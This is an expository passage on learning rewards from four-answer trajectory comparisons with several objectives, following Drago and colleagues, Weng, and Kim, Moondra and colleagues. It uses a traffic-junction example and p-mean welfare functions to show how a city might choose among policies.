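Drago and colleagues call their approach comparison-based reinforcement learning. A teacher who sees two trajectories gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues model the case in which people can't compare two trajectories because each is better on a different objective, not the case in which the trajectories are confusing. They cite experiments by Tversky and Shafir in which people were more likely to put off a decision when the options conflicted.

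Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each trajectory a utility for each of $d$ objectives. Let $\delta$ be the vector of differences between the two trajectories' utilities. Each answer $o$ gets a score $h_o$ and has the probability

$$P(o \mid \delta) = \frac{e^{h_o(\delta)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{h_{o'}(\delta)}}.$$

The scores are

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \quad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt d\,\operatorname{std}(\delta) + \beta.$$

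The standard deviation of $\delta$ is large when one trajectory is much better on one objective and much worse on another. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the teacher is to such conflict, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the teacher calls two trajectories equal or incomparable. With one objective and only the first two answers, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

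At the junction, let each road be an objective and each car be worth one point. Comparing A with B gives $\delta = (5, -3)$. Segment C lets 3 cars through on each road, so comparing B with C gives $\delta = (1, 1)$. In both pairs, the first segment moves two more cars in total. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the probabilities are:

| Answer | A (9, 1) or B (4, 4) | B (4, 4) or C (3, 3) |
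|---|---|---|
| First is better | 13% | 47% |
| Second is better | 2% | 6% |
| Equally good | 8% | 29% |
| Cannot compare | 78% | 17% |

The ordinary model adds up the cars, so it predicts an 88% preference for the first segment in both pairs. The new model distinguishes the pair where the roads conflict from the pair where both improve slightly.

However, it does not represent a preference for evenness. When the teacher does choose between A and B, they still pick A 88% of the time, because the first two scores depend only on the total. A teacher who follows this model would also call A and its mirror image incomparable about 99% of the time, whereas the GGF rates them as equally good.

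### Why the loss cannot be convex

Drago and colleagues prove by contradiction that no model with sensible behaviour has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives.

Comparisons with $\delta = (x, -x)$ form a line along which one trajectory is better for road 1 by $x$ and worse for road 2 by the same amount. At $x = 0$, "equally good" should be the most likely answer. When $x$ is far from 0 in either direction, "cannot compare" should be the most likely. Suppose the loss for each answer, minus the logarithm of its probability, were convex along this line.

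A convex function that levels off at a finite value in both directions must be constant. "Cannot compare" is the most likely of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is more than ¼ and its loss is finite. Its probability must therefore be the same number $p$ everywhere. At $x = 0$, "equally good" must be more likely than "cannot compare", so $p$ is below ½.

The probability of "equally good" must be less than $p$ at the ends, so it falls as $x$ moves away from zero. By convexity, it must then fall to zero. The two clear preferences must split the remaining $1-p$ at each end, and neither can exceed $p$, so both have positive probability. By the same argument as before, they must be constant too. That leaves "equally good" constant at zero, which contradicts its being the most likely answer at $x = 0$.

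Because training may stop short of the best fit, Drago and colleagues also prove a bound on the resulting error. One part of the bound shrinks as the data grow, while the rest stays proportional to how often the teacher answers "cannot compare", so the answers that reveal conflict also make training harder. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a limited number of convex problems, assuming utilities are weighted sums of known features. Finding an efficient procedure for three objectives is still an open problem.

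### What the answers identify

With enough varied comparisons, the four answers determine the total utility of each trajectory, but they provide less information about how that total is divided between the objectives. Even with two objectives, the answers don't determine how far apart the two utilities are or which utility belongs to which objective.

For example, changing A's returns from (9, 1) to (7, 3), keeping B at (4, 4) and doubling $\gamma$ leaves every probability the same. A's total is still 10, and the gap between its two returns halves, which cancels the doubled sensitivity. A city that used the learned returns to check on road 2 could believe that the road gets three cars under A when it gets one.

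Because the scale is unknown, Drago and colleagues set $\gamma$ at or above its true value, which makes the learned returns at least as even as the true ones. For two objectives, any policy that is best under some weighting of the learned rewards is then also best under some weighting of the true rewards, but the learned rewards cover a narrower range of true weightings. If the learned gap is half the true gap, putting all the weight on road 1 is equivalent to weighting the true returns by 0.75 and 0.25. Some policies that strongly favour one road will therefore be missing from the set.

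The guarantees are weaker with three objectives and cover very little beyond three. Drago and colleagues suspect that four possible answers carry too little information to separate many objectives. Their results are mathematical apart from a small grid-world illustration, and they assume that the designer knows the number of objectives. Nobody in the work used the "cannot compare" button, so it is unclear whether people would reserve it for real conflicts or also press it when tired or confused.

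The method still assumes a single teacher, so it complements LEMUR, which separates the teachers but gives each one a complete ranking.

### Objectives without separate parties

Several objectives do not always mean several people. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, shows that one person's unknown reward values can also be treated as separate objectives. Suppose a driver at the junction can have no wait, a short wait or a long wait. We know the order of these outcomes but not how much better one is than the next. For each policy, we can count how many of ten drivers do at least as well as each level:

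| | No wait | Short wait | Long wait | At least "short wait" | "No wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Policy Q | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Policy R | 3 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The last two columns serve as objectives. P dominates Q, so P is better whatever the exact values are. P and R can't be ranked without knowing whether avoiding a long wait matters much more than avoiding a short one. A similar transformation works when people have ranked enough whole trajectories instead of individual outcomes.

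Weng also does the reverse, turning a problem with several objectives into one with preferences by using Pareto dominance to compare trajectories. One policy then beats another if it is more likely to produce the dominating trajectory. Weng notes that this treats incomparable trajectories the same as equally good ones. Drago and colleagues later distinguished between the two.

If someone has to pick one policy without knowing the values, Weng suggests choosing the one whose largest shortfall from the best count in any objective is smallest. P falls short by 1 in the first objective and 0 in the second, while R falls short by 0 and 2, so the rule gives P. Weng proves that this is the same as minimising the greatest possible regret over the values consistent with the known order. Choosing this cautious rule is still a decision about how to handle the trade-off.

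### Choosing among the policies

Methods that return a set of policies leave the choice of trade-off until after training. Adikari and colleagues say that each stakeholder can select the policy that serves them best, and that LEMUR does not prescribe which trade-off is fair. This works if each person has a separate robot, but a junction has only one set of traffic lights, so the residents of both roads have to share a controller.

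Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, try to make the choice more manageable. They consider a family of welfare functions called generalized $p$-means,

$$M_p(v) = \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $v_i$ is the return of party $i$. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the return of the worst-off party. Their algorithms compute a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every $p$ up to 1.

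Segments A and B tie when $p$ is ½. A is better when $p$ is higher and B is better when it is lower, so if these are the only options, a portfolio of the two covers every value of $p$. The city no longer has to settle on an exact $p$, but it still has to decide whether $p$ is above or below ½.

The city could ask residents to vote on the finished controllers. They would judge complete policies instead of clips a few seconds long, so they could see whether drivers on one road always wait. But if people vote for the controller that favors their own road, the larger group wins again.
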